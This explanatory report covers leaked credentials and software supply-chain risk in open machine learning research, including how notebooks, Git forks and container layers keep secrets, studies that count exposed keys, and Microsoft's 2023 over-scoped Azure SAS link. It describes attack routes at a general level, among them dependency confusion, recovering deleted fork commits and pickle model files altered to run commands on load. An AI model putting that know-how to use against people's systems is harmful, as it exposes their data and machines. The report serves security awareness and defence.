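# Leaked Secrets and Supply Chain Risk in Open Machine Learning Research Code

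## Secrets, dependencies and how research code is shared

Machine learning researchers usually release training scripts, notebooks, configuration files, datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with their results. Much of the code is on GitHub, the most widely used code hosting site. Weights and datasets are more often on model hubs, which also host demonstration apps. The largest hub is Hugging Face. Other groups download these files to check a result or build on it.

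Sharing research code brings two security problems. Researchers sometimes publish the keys to their own storage, model hubs and computing clusters along with the code. They also run a lot of code that other people wrote, and an attacker who replaces some of it can run programs on the machines of everyone who installs it. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through code, data or model files they chose to install or load. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, a tutorial updated in October 2026, lists three routes: a dependency (outside code that a project installs in order to run), the pipeline that builds it, and the token that publishes it. The third route connects the two problems, because a publishing token is itself a key that someone can leak.

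### What a secret opens

A secret is a string that grants access to a service, such as an API key, an access token, a password or a private key. Many services check only the string, so someone who copies it from a public page can often use it from another country, and the service will treat the requests as the owner's. A typical project holds secrets for several services.

| Service | Use in a project | What a leaked secret can allow |
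|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Keeping datasets and saved models | Reading, changing or deleting the files |
| Model hub | Downloading restricted models, uploading new ones | Reading private models, replacing public ones |
| Experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases | Logging training runs | Reading unpublished results and settings |
| Model API, such as OpenAI's | Sending prompts to a commercial model | Running up charges on the owner's account |
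| Cluster login | Starting jobs on shared machines | Running programs on the training hardware |
| PyPI, the public index of Python packages | Publishing releases | Releasing a malicious version under the project's name |

The harm a secret can do depends on its scope, meaning what it allows its holder to do. A read-only token for one dataset lets a thief copy that dataset, while a token that can write to every repository of an organisation lets the thief replace the organisation's models. The two tokens can look alike. In its *Exposure Report*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding several keys to LangSmith, a service for monitoring applications built on language models, in public files belonging to LangChain, the company behind LangSmith. Some of those keys carried permission to read and manage the whole organisation.

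Secrets also differ in lifetime. Many API keys work until someone revokes them at the service that issued them, and deleting a key from the code does not revoke it. A leaked secret is valid if the service still accepts it when tested, and old keys can stay valid for years. A short-lived token expires by itself, perhaps after an hour, so it has often stopped working by the time a stranger finds it. NVIDIA's AI red team, which looks for security weaknesses in machine learning systems, found researchers still committing long-lived keys in plain text and recommends services that issue short-lived tokens.

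### How a notebook saves a key

Researchers do much of their exploratory work in Jupyter notebooks, which are .ipynb files that combine code, notes and results. A notebook displays code in boxes called cells, with each cell's results underneath. It is stored as a single text file in JSON, a format made of named fields (*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, 2024). Every code cell has a "source" field for its code and an "outputs" field for the results of running it (Jupyter, *The Notebook file format*).

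Take an invented case. A doctoral student keeps her model hub token in an environment variable, a setting that lives outside the project's files. This is good practice. Her notebook reads the token from there, but a download has just failed, so she prints the token to see whether it loaded. The notebook file now contains this entry:

```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 3,
  "metadata": {},
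  "source": "token = os.environ['HUB_TOKEN']\nprint(token)",
  "outputs": [
    {
      "output_type": "stream",
      "name": "stdout",
      "text": "EXAMPLE-NOT-A-REAL-TOKEN\n"
    }
  ]
}
```

The cell's source holds only the variable's name, but the token itself is in the outputs. If the student deletes the print line and saves the file without running the cell again, the outputs stay as they were, so the code looks clean while the file still holds the token. She would have to run the cell again or clear its outputs to remove the token.

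Deleting the whole cell works better because the outputs are stored in the cell's entry and disappear from the current file along with the code, but other copies can survive. According to the mapping software company Esri, Jupyter creates a hidden folder named .ipynb_checkpoints beside the notebook. The backup in that folder may still contain the deleted cell. If the student had already saved the notebook to the project's shared history, the token is there too.

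Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes the same mistake in a public repository, where a developer correctly loaded an Azure OpenAI key from the environment but then printed the loaded configuration. Typing a variable's name in a notebook can also display its value, even without a call to the print function. In other notebooks, Wiz found diagnostic functions that printed API keys among other settings, and error messages that revealed file paths and details of the local network.

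Notebooks leak secrets partly because people do not know whether to treat them as code, text or logs. Git, which most projects use to record versions, skips the files listed in .gitignore. That list can exclude a whole notebook, but not just its outputs. In Wiz's scan, notebooks were the most leak-prone file type, and the valid secrets in them were most often Hugging Face tokens, followed by keys for Azure OpenAI and Weights & Biases.

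### Why deletion leaves copies behind

A project in Git is a series of commits, each a snapshot of all the files at one moment. Git very rarely erases data. When an author removes a key from a script and commits the corrected file, Git adds a new snapshot and keeps the old one, which still contains the key. Downloading a project with Git, called cloning, copies the whole history by default, so anyone with a clone can open the old version of the script.

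An author can use a special tool to remove a secret from the repository's history, then upload the result over the old version. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists places where the old commits may survive, including other people's clones and forks, GitHub's cached pages, and pull requests (proposed changes that GitHub keeps for review). A colleague with an old clone can also restore the secret by accident, by updating the clone and uploading it as usual. Anyone who notices that the history has changed can compare it with an older clone to find what was removed. GitHub therefore advises revoking the secret first, and adds that rewriting the history may then be unnecessary. Its support staff will clear cached copies only where replacing the credential cannot remove the risk.

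A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and GitHub stores a repository and all its forks as one connected network. *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, by the security researcher Joe Leon, shows that a commit made in a fork therefore stays reachable through the original repository after the owner deletes the fork. If someone deletes the original instead, its commits stay reachable through any surviving fork, even one that never received them. A visitor needs only the commit's identifier, and this requirement is weak protection because GitHub accepts shortened identifiers and an outside archive records many of the full ones.

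Leon looked at three often-forked repositories of a large AI company and found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks. Users had apparently forked the repository, pasted a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork. Three repositories chosen for their popularity are not enough to estimate how common such leaks are, but they show that keys can remain accessible after a fork is deleted. In another case, he reported a private key for an employee's account at a major technology company. The company immediately deleted the repository, but he could still open the commit through a fork.

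Container images keep copies in a similar way. An image packs a program together with all the software it needs, so it runs the same on a laptop and on a cluster. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) explains that Docker, the best-known tool for this, builds an image as a stack of layers, each recording what one step changed. A file that one step copies in and a later step deletes is gone when the program runs but remains in the lower layer, and users download every layer. Docker's *Build secrets* warns against passing secrets as build arguments or environment variables, because these also persist in the finished image.

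A private key left in a published container image can also harm the people who use the image, because each of them gets a copy of the key. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets, mostly private keys, in 8.5 per cent of the images they scanned in 2022. They then searched the internet for machines that identified themselves with those keys and found 275,269.

### What "pip install" fetches

Python programmers add outside code to a project with a tool called pip. Given a package's name, pip looks it up on PyPI and picks the newest version that meets any conditions the user has set. It then finds the package's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs. pip's *Dependency Resolution* uses the example of a made-up package called "tea", which depends on "hot-water", "spoon" and "cup". pip picks the latest "tea", reads its list of dependencies, picks the latest version of each, reads their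 lists, and so on. If the newest "cup" is incompatible with the chosen "spoon", pip tries older versions of "cup" until all the packages are compatible.

A user who installs one package by name may end up with dozens. The packages installed because another dependency needs them are called transitive dependencies, and the user may never have heard of them or their maintainers.

This process does not check whether the name belongs to the author the user had in mind. NVIDIA's team found research code that tried to import "panda" and "mathplotlib" instead of pandas and matplotlib. The same typo in an install command would download any package a stranger had registered under the misspelt name.

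When a laboratory keeps private packages on its own index and tells pip to search it in addition to PyPI, pip gives neither index priority and takes the best match by version number. If the lab's private "labtools" (an invented name) is at version 1.4 and someone outside the lab uploads "labtools" 9.0 to PyPI, an install command with no version condition will install the outsider's package.

Installing a package can be enough to run an attacker's code. When pip builds a package from source, the build can run code that the package's author wrote. According to Real Python, certain installed files also run every time Python starts, even if the user never imports the package. Some model files also run code when a program loads them.

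Writing `SomePackage == 1.2.3` in a project's list of requirements pins the version, which makes pip install only that one, so it will not install a malicious 1.2.4 released tomorrow. The pin covers only the package it names, and the versions of transitive dependencies can still change unless the author pins them too. A lockfile records the exact version of every package that pip selected. It can also record a hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. pip's *Repeatable Installs* explains that a version pin alone relies on PyPI to deliver the right file, while a hash protects the user even if an attacker has taken over PyPI. Neither pins nor hashes help if the version was already malicious when the author recorded it.

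Lockfiles suit research code less well than ordinary software. pip's command for writing one is still marked experimental, and the result is guaranteed only for the Python version and platform on which the author ran it. A lockfile made on a laptop may therefore be wrong for the cluster where the model is trained.

### Submodules and build systems

Some projects include another team's code directly from its Git repository instead of from PyPI. One way to do this is with a submodule, which is a pointer to a fixed commit of the other repository. Git stores the commit's identifier and records the address to fetch it from in a file named .gitmodules. A plain clone leaves the submodule's folder empty, so the instructions for many research projects tell users to add an option that fetches the contents.

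Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so someone who gains control of a submodule's address cannot quietly serve different files under the recorded commit. But an author who later updates the submodule to "the newest version" gets whatever the current owner of that address has put there.

A build system, also called CI/CD, is an automated service that tests a project's code and publishes its releases. It typically starts when someone proposes or merges a change. It fetches the code on a fresh machine, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and, for a release, uploads the package to PyPI. It usually holds a secret token for the upload, and a malicious dependency that runs during the build may be able to read that token. With trusted publishing, PyPI instead accepts a release from a named build workflow with a short-lived credential, so the project stores no long-lived token.

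Build systems also log what each command prints, and on many public projects anyone can read these logs. The systems commonly blank out secrets that users have registered, but a key can still appear in the log if nobody registered it or if a script prints it in an altered form.

### Why research code is exposed

The best evidence on researchers' habits comes from NVIDIA's analysis of about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people ran on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, between April 2020 and August 2023. Insecure practices were common despite public warnings and fairly easy-to-use tools. The team theorizes that researchers put quick experiments first and do not see themselves as targets, since they seldom run a service that customers depend on. That explanation cannot be confirmed from the files alone, and Kaggle rewards speed more than a careful research project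 would. But the team also found hardcoded keys when it examined more than 300 highly ranked machine learning repositories on GitHub, so the habit is not limited to competitions.

Other reasons are plausible but have less evidence behind them. Many projects are short, and someone who needs a key for a two-week experiment gains little from setting up a proper store for secrets. University groups often share machines, where an administrator may be able to read a token saved in a home directory. If settings are careless, every other user may be able to read it too. Security research on such systems is young. In 2024, *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* was the first systematic study of the network security of notebooks on supercomputers, as far as its authors knew.

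When a paper has many authors, there are many clones of its repository, and a push from any of them can restore a deleted key. It can also be unclear which author created a token and can revoke it. Deadlines probably make this worse, because a group may work in a private repository for a year and then make it public, with its full history, on the day the paper appears. Leon found that if the group also keeps a private fork for unfinished work, everything committed there before the release becomes reachable through the public repository.

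After publication, students graduate and researchers move on to other projects. Their tokens stay valid unless someone remembers to revoke them, and anyone who installs from an unpinned requirements list gets whatever the package owners release next.

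## How many secrets are exposed in public notebooks, repositories and model hubs

Nobody has a reliable total. Published counts run from about 140 working keys in a large collection of competition code to more than 28 million secrets in one year of public GitHub commits. Much of the gap comes from where each team looked and what it counted as a secret.

### How a scanner finds and tests a key

A scanner starts by searching files for known key formats. Many services begin every key they issue with the same few characters. Amazon's access key IDs begin with AKIA, for example, and Google's API keys with AIza. The scanner has a pattern for each type of key, such as "AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits", and collects every string that matches.

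Passwords and many other secrets have no fixed format. To find them, a scanner looks for a revealing name such as `api_key` and then checks whether the string next to it looks random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character takes up, and the sum runs over the string's distinct characters. Sixteen copies of the same letter score 0 bits. The word "password", with eight letters and only the "s" repeated, scores 2.75, and sixteen different characters score 4. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), who searched the source files of scientific papers, used a variant of this filter with a cut-off of 3 bits. Applied to whole strings, that cut-off would drop "password" and keep the sixteen different characters. The filter therefore misses weak, human-chosen passwords and lets through file hashes and commit identifiers, which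 look random but grant no access.

Scanners therefore add further checks. *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), an early large study of GitHub by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, rejected a candidate if its entropy was far from the average for its type. It also rejected strings that contained a common English word of five letters or more, or a run such as AAAA or ABCD. These rules remove many of the dummy keys found in documentation.

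In the last step, the scanner tests the key by sending the service a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to, and records whether the service accepts it. The result holds only for the moment of the test and may reveal little about what the key gives access to. Some secrets are hard to test. A private key in a file, for example, doesn't show which machine it opens. Meli and colleagues chose not to test any of the keys they found, since even an innocent request might cost the owner money or use up a quota.

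### How errors change a headline count

Suppose a team scans 1,000 repositories and its patterns match 10,000 strings. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Strings left |
|---|---|
| Strings that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| After removing dummy keys, hashes and other false positives | 4,000 |
| After counting each repeated secret once | 2,500 |
| Of a type the scanner can test | 1,500 |
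| Accepted by the service | 300 |

The team could accurately report either 10,000 potential secrets or 300 valid ones. The 300 is a minimum, because the scanner could not test 1,000 of the 2,500 different secrets. The number of valid secrets would be 500 if the untested ones work as often as the tested ones, which is one time in five, and 1,300 if they all work.

Real false-positive rates can be worse than in this example. SecretBench, a dataset that researchers use to train and compare scanners, contains strings from 818 public GitHub repositories. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how its makers ran 761 patterns, checked the 97,479 candidates by hand and kept 15,084 as true secrets, fewer than one in six. Narrow patterns do much better. Meli and colleagues looked only for keys with very distinctive formats, and about 99 per cent of their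 matches passed the later filters, but this kind of search misses every secret without such a format.

Some newer scanners use machine learning to sort real secrets from false ones, but their published accuracy may be too high. Soltaniani (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, found that the SecretBench dataset contains many duplicates, so the same string can appear in both the training and test data. Removing the overlapping samples lowered one neural network's score from 0.92 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

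Counting only valid keys understates the number of exposed secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of the critical secrets in GitGuardian's customers' systems are of types that no automatic test covers. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and "critical" is its own rating, so the exact percentage calls for some caution. Still, the undercount affects every study that reports only verified keys.

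### Competition code and notebooks

The smallest count, from NVIDIA's red team, is also one of the most reliable. The team ran TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, over the Kaggle files, which came from a collection of about 140 GB. It found more than 140 unique credentials that still worked, for services including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub.

This is about one key for every 25,000 files. The ratio means little because Kaggle lets users save versions of their work, so many of the 3.5 million files are near copies of each other. The share of authors who leaked a key would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from the number of keys alone.

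The figure is a minimum for two reasons. TruffleHog misses any type of key it cannot recognise and test. Also, a key published in 2020 and revoked in 2022 would fail a test in 2023, although anyone could have used it for two years.

It is less clear whether Kaggle users leak more secrets than other researchers. Competitions usually supply the data, so an entrant may need fewer keys than a laboratory with its own storage. But NVIDIA expected code on GitHub to look somewhat safer because more of it is finished software, though it published no count from its own check of GitHub repositories to settle this. NVIDIA has less to gain from a high number than a scanning company does, and it released its scanning tool for others to use.

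For *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, Wiz, which sells scanning, spent a month searching thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of valid secrets. Wiz had not singled out AI projects, yet three of the five most common types of secret were keys for AI services, or four of the five according to the article's summary.

Wiz's scan ranked notebooks as the most leak-prone file type based on where it found secrets, so the ranking does not give the probability that a particular notebook contains one. Wiz also chose repositories by how active they were, did not disclose its full selection method, and acknowledges that the study was not systematic.

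The more useful result for research code may be the list of keys that popular scanners miss. Keys for Weights & Biases, Perplexity, Groq and NVIDIA's own API are among the most common types on that list. A group that scans its repository and gets no warnings may have used a tool that does not detect its keys. Studies that rely on such tools undercount leaked keys for the same reason.

### Leading AI companies

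In its 2025 *Exposure Report*, Wiz examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, except the few with no GitHub presence. It found verified leaks at 65 per cent of those it examined, or roughly 30 companies.

Wiz searched well beyond the current files in each company's repositories:

- the full commit history, including the history of forks and deleted forks
- the logs of automated build workflows
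- gists, which are short files that GitHub hosts outside any repository
- public repositories and gists belonging to the company's staff and contributors

Wiz looked for people linked to each organisation, starting with its public members. It then checked followers, accounts with the company's name in their profile, code contributors, and matching accounts on Hugging Face and npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. One company that had leaked secrets had 14 members and no public repositories. A company with 60 public repositories and 28 members had no leak that Wiz could find. Wiz suspects that this company manages its secrets well, which is plausible, but one example is not enough to confirm it.

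The wide search makes the result more realistic, because an intruder can look in the same places, but it also makes the percentage hard to compare with others. Wiz's earlier scan found exposed secrets at around 20 per cent of the organisations it checked. The later search, which found them at 65 per cent, went deeper and covered different firms, so the increase does not show that AI companies are three times as careless.

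The percentage also gives the same weight to a company that leaked one minor key as to a company that leaked many serious ones. Some of the leaks were serious. A Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz does not name, and Weights & Biases keys belonging to that company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. At ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, a key with enterprise-level access was in a plain configuration file. ElevenLabs fixed its leak promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies never reached the right person or got no reply.

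### Hosted apps on model hubs

Model hubs also run apps, which are small web servers that load a model and give visitors a page to try it. Hugging Face calls its apps Spaces. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Hugging Face hosted 938,602 of them, Replicate 25,340 and ModelScope 8,604. This is the largest study of secrets on model hubs described here, much larger than a 2023 count of Hugging Face tokens by the security company Lasso. Some of the researchers work at QI-ANXIN, a Chinese company that sells security products.

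The team ran a scanner called KeySentinel on the text files from the apps' source code and container images. It found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, about 0.5 per cent of the total.

| Where the tokens were | Different tokens |
|---|---|
| Source code on Hugging Face | 2,934 |
| Source code on ModelScope | 197 |
| Container images on Hugging Face | 357 |
| Container images on Replicate | 393 |

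The rows add up to more than 3,418, presumably because some tokens appeared in more than one place. Hugging Face already runs TruffleHog on uploaded code, so the tokens in its first row were either missed by that check or left up after it.

A token leaked in one container image can spread to others, because developers often build an app on top of an existing image and inherit any token it contains. The image of an official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's account, and Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other apps.

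These 3,418 tokens are weaker evidence than NVIDIA's 140. Gu and colleagues relied on earlier evaluations of KeySentinel instead of measuring its precision on the apps, and they do not claim that a service had accepted the tokens. The most common type was the RSA private key (662 cases). Private keys are a doubtful category because programmers often publish them on purpose for software tests. Meli and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 76 per cent of the private keys in their data were sensitive, compared with 94 per cent of the API keys.

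#### Apps that followed the official advice

The hubs advise developers to store secrets in the app's settings, where the running program can read them, rather than in the code. On Hugging Face, 132,853 apps did this. But if a program prints such a secret, the secret ends up in the app's log. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an app's developers, but its API let any user read the logs of any public app. Hugging Face redacted its own tokens in the logs but no other secrets. The researchers reported the problem, which was still open when they wrote the paper.

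A tool that traced secrets from the point where a program read them from its settings flagged 936 apps in which the values could reach a print or logging command.

The team examined 500 of the 936 flagged apps by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, or 18.8 per cent. Many of the others printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed it only when a request failed. If the same share holds for all 936, about 176 apps were leaking secrets. Some of those leaks may be mild, because the study counts as a secret anything a developer stored as one. Its published examples include the address of an Azure service and a chatbot's hidden instructions, neither of which is a key.

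The tool also missed leaks. The team checked 100 unflagged apps that it considered especially risky and found that two exposed a secret in their logs, which it interpreted as a low miss rate. However, 30,876 apps both used secrets and wrote logs. If 2 per cent of those leaked, there would be about 600 further cases, compared with the estimated 176. Two cases are far too few to support such a figure, and the rate is probably lower among less risky apps. Still, the true number of leaking apps could be well above 176.

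The team had logs for 3,772 Replicate apps and confirmed no leaked secrets in them. ModelScope lets only an app's administrators read its logs. The risk on Hugging Face therefore came partly from the platform's design, and a developer who had followed every instruction could not have seen it from the code alone.

Visitors can lose keys in the same way. Some apps ask visitors to paste in their own OpenAI key so that they pay for the model. The researchers used a language model to classify what apps were logging and identified 138 that recorded visitors' credentials. This estimate is based on the names and labels of input boxes, so it is less certain than the 94 leaks confirmed by hand.

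### Public GitHub as a whole

The first large academic count, by Meli and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They monitored new GitHub files for almost six months from October 2017, searched a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories, and found 201,642 different secrets. About 81 per cent of the secrets they monitored were still in the current files 16 days after discovery, which suggests that most owners either had not noticed the leak or did not think it mattered.

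GitGuardian publishes the best-known annual figures. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets in the public commits it could monitor. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81 per cent more than in 2024.

The 2024 total shows how much these counts depend on method. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) records that GitGuardian first reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, in 4.61 per cent of the public repositories it scanned. The chart on GitGuardian's page for the 2026 edition gives about 21 million for the same year. The company had since improved its filter for false positives and rerun it on all its data back to 2021. This was the right way to make the years comparable, but it cut the 2024 total by more than two million. Leaks grew by 34 per cent in 2025 when measured against the revised figure, but by about 21 per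 cent against the original. A later edition could also lower the 2025 total.

The total also grew as GitHub grew. Public commits rose by 43 per cent in 2025 and active developers by 33 per cent, so the average commit was, if anything, slightly less likely to add a secret.

The number of leaked keys for AI services grew much faster than that. Part of the rise may come from better recognition, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. Keys that it would once have put in a general category now appear under a provider's name. The effect on the trend would be small if GitGuardian also ran the new detectors on old commits. The same report puts AI at 3.4 per cent of the secrets found by service-specific detectors, which would be about 540,000, so the larger figure probably uses a broader definition of an AI secret.

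Among the services that researchers use, leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose by 114 per cent, while leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed level. GitGuardian also found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a new provider from China, and explains that GitHub's system for blocking known keys before upload takes time to cover new services.

Over 2025 as a whole, commits written with Anthropic's Claude Code contained secrets about twice as often as the average commit, but by December their rate had fallen to that of human-written commits.

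None of these totals counts only working keys. GitGuardian counts keys with a distinctive format without checking that they are valid. It counts a secret found by a detector that often makes mistakes only if it judges the first occurrence valid. In some of its narrower scans, most secrets did not work. Only 8.8 per cent of the 24,008 secrets in configuration files for connecting language models to outside tools worked when tested. The share was 12 per cent in code servers that their owners had left open to the internet and 15 per cent in container registries left open in the same way. These collections differ too much from ordinary GitHub code for the percentages to apply to the 28.65 million.

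An annual figure can also understate the danger, since it leaves out secrets from earlier years that still work. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 per cent still worked.

Kenney and colleagues point out that a vendor's measurement is not a census, because the vendor decides what to detect and how to count it. GitGuardian and Wiz both sell protection against the problem they are measuring, so they benefit commercially if it looks large. Their numbers may still be accurate, and both companies explain at least part of their method, but neither has published enough for an outsider to repeat its scan.

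### What is known about academic code

No study here counts secrets in academic machine learning code alone. Kaggle entrants include students and hobbyists as well as researchers. The hosted apps come from universities, companies and private individuals, and GitGuardian's yearly total covers every kind of software.

In the closest purely academic count, Pennekamp and colleagues examined the source files of 2.7 million submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where most machine learning papers appear. Authors upload these files for typesetting, and anyone can download them. After checking by hand, the team found 265 API tokens in 128 submissions, 171 passwords in 82, and four private keys. About one submission in 21,000 contained an API token.

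The rate is a poor guide to research code, because most submissions contain only text and figures. Just 0.21 per cent contained stray Python files. More worrying for code, 74 submissions included a complete Git repository with its editing history, probably by accident. As on GitHub, correcting the files does not help much. One group removed many valid login tokens in a new version of its paper, but the old version remained available for download.

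*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) examines 3,248 GitHub repositories, all of them research software, and concludes that they are poorly protected against supply chain attacks. It rates them with OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated checklist of security practices such as protecting the main branch and pinning dependencies. Scorecard does not search for leaked keys, so a low score does not mean that a repository has exposed a secret.

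Universities have leaked secrets too. Gu and colleagues found that an app from Wichita State University had the password to its administration page in its public code. The app was built on real student data to help students choose a major, and anyone who read the code could have opened the students' submissions.

Only Wiz's month-long scan indicates what share of leaked secrets came from research. About a third of the valid secrets it found came from personal projects, and Wiz divides the rest equally among five groups, one of which is research and university projects. That group's share is therefore about 13 per cent, or perhaps a few dozen working keys. A leak rate can't be calculated from this without the number of research repositories Wiz scanned.

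## Microsoft's AI researchers and the 38-terabyte storage link, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, researchers at Microsoft and MIT shared a set of image recognition models through a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer. They had trained the models to withstand the kind of tiny changes to a picture that can make an ordinary model label a pig as an airliner. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* reports that such models were usually a better starting point for new image tasks, so other groups had good reason to download them.

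The code's GitHub repository linked to model weights stored in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link gave access to the whole storage account, including private files. Wiz found it in June 2023 while searching the internet for misconfigured storage. That September, Wiz published *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, and Microsoft (2023) published a response.

### What a shared access signature is

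An Azure storage account holds files, called blobs, in groups called containers. The account's keys give access to everything in it. An owner can share something without handing over a key by creating a shared access signature, or SAS. This is a web address followed by a token, made up of a list of permissions and a signature. Anyone with the full address can use it without logging in.

Here is an invented token with the expiry date from the real case:

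```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl&se=2051-10-06T00:00:00Z&sig=EXAMPLE
```

| Field | What it sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| sv | Version of the storage service | 2022-11-02 |
| ss | Which storage services the token opens | Blob storage |
| srt | Which levels it covers | The service, its containers and the files in them |
| sp | What the holder may do | Read, write, delete and list |
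| se | When it expires | 6 October 2051 |
| sig | The signature | A placeholder |

Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* sets out how to make the signature. The user's computer joins the account name and the chosen settings into one string, then calculates

sig = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, string))

HMAC-SHA256 produces a signature of the string that nobody can compute without the key, and Base64 encodes it as text. When a request arrives, Azure recalculates the signature with its own copy of the key. If the two signatures match, Azure checks that the settings allow the request.

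A visitor who edits the expiry date in the link gets an error because the signature no longer matches. The researchers' first token was set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October the repository had one that expired in 2051, so someone with access to the account key must have signed a new token. Neither company explains the choice of date. One likely reason is that the downloads had just stopped working and the researchers did not want that to happen again.

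### Why the link opened the whole account

The researchers used an account SAS, one of several kinds Azure offers. Its signed string names the storage account but no container or file, so the same token works on every container in the account. A visitor can reach another container just by changing the part of the URL before the token. A service SAS can cover a single file or container, and its signature includes the path.

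The researchers also gave the token more permissions than a download needs. According to Microsoft's table of operations, downloading a file requires only read permission on individual files, and listing the files requires a separate permission. Wiz found that the token allowed "full control", so anyone who had it could browse the account's files and also overwrite or delete them.

Anyone who knew the field names could have seen this in the link itself, without opening the storage account. The researchers had meant to publish the link but gave it too broad a scope. Secret scanners have trouble with such leaks because a SAS link in a project's instructions may be a proper way to share a file. At the time, GitHub's scanning service flagged SAS links that pointed to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys.

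Microsoft also ran its own scans of the full history of its public repositories. Those scans detected this link, but Microsoft acknowledges that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. It has since fixed the cause and extended the check on GitHub to any SAS token that has excessive permissions or lasts too long.

### Why administrators could not see the token or cancel it alone

When a user creates an account SAS on the Azure website, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature on the user's machine. Azure does not log the event or store the token, so administrators have no list of the tokens in circulation. The storage account still looks private in its settings. *Delete and ReSAStore* (Sivakumaran, 2023), published six days before Wiz's report, describes the same gap and suggests that it exists because users can create tokens without contacting Azure.

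Administrators can log the use of tokens, but they must turn logging on for each storage account and pay for it. Unused tokens do not appear in the log.

Cancelling an account SAS is also difficult, because Azure has no stored token to delete. The token works until it expires or the owner replaces the account key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key. Deleting the files does not reliably make the token useless. Sivakumaran deleted a container, created another with the same name, and found that old tokens opened the new one.

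Microsoft maintains that Azure Storage had no vulnerability and that users must create and handle SAS tokens properly. It points out that owners can revoke some tokens at the container level without replacing the account key. This works for a service SAS tied to a stored access policy, a set of rules that the owner can later change or delete. It would not have helped here, because an account SAS cannot use such a policy, as Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* confirms.

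Microsoft also recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. This is sensible for an app that can request new links, but a link published with a research paper has to work for years. The researchers would have needed a read-only service SAS tied to a stored access policy, or a different host.

Wiz puts more of the blame on the design of account SAS tokens, and later changes to Azure partly support its argument. In 2023 a token's lifetime had no upper limit. By November 2024 administrators could set a recommended maximum, but Azure only warned users who exceeded it. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* now also describes an option to block requests made with tokens that exceed the maximum, although by default Azure still logs these requests and allows them.

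### What the account contained, and for how long

Wiz gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The researchers first commit a token to GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| 7 July 2023 | A new link replaces the old one on GitHub |
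| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft completes its investigation of the possible impact |
| 18 September 2023 | Public disclosure |

Almost three years passed between the first commit and the revocation. The private files may not have been publicly accessible the whole time, since Wiz does not give the first token's permissions and neither company says when the backups were added to the account. The token set to expire in 2051 was public for more than 20 months.

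Wiz found 38 terabytes of private data in addition to the models. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, which held passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft gave a narrower but compatible description, saying that the backups belonged to two former employees and that the messages were their conversations with colleagues.

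Wiz reported the 38-terabyte figure, and Microsoft gave no total in its response. Neither account explains how much of the data came from the backups or what the rest was. The figure therefore measures how much data the link exposed, but is a poor guide to how much was sensitive.

Microsoft revoked the token first, as GitHub advises, and changed the link about two weeks later. On the day the link changed, the project's model files also appeared on Hugging Face in *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), from Madry Lab, the MIT group that had worked on the project.

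### How opening a model file can run code

The token's write permission was especially dangerous because the model files used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains short instructions for rebuilding the object. As *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains, a small interpreter called the Pickle Virtual Machine carries out these instructions when a program loads the file.

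Some of the instructions supply numbers or text, and others look up a Python function by name and call it. These calls have a legitimate purpose, because Python has to call functions to recreate the arrays that hold the model's weights, but an attacker who can edit the file can name a different function.

| Step | Ordinary model file | Altered model file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the function that rebuilds an array | Look up a function that runs a system command |
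| 2 | Supply the array's size and contents | Supply the text of the command |
| 3 | Call the function | Call the function |
| 4 | Go on to the next array | Rebuild the real model as usual |

The command runs while the file is loading, before the user has given the model any images. It has the same access as the user, which on a research machine may include datasets, saved tokens and a connection to the cluster. The model still works, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

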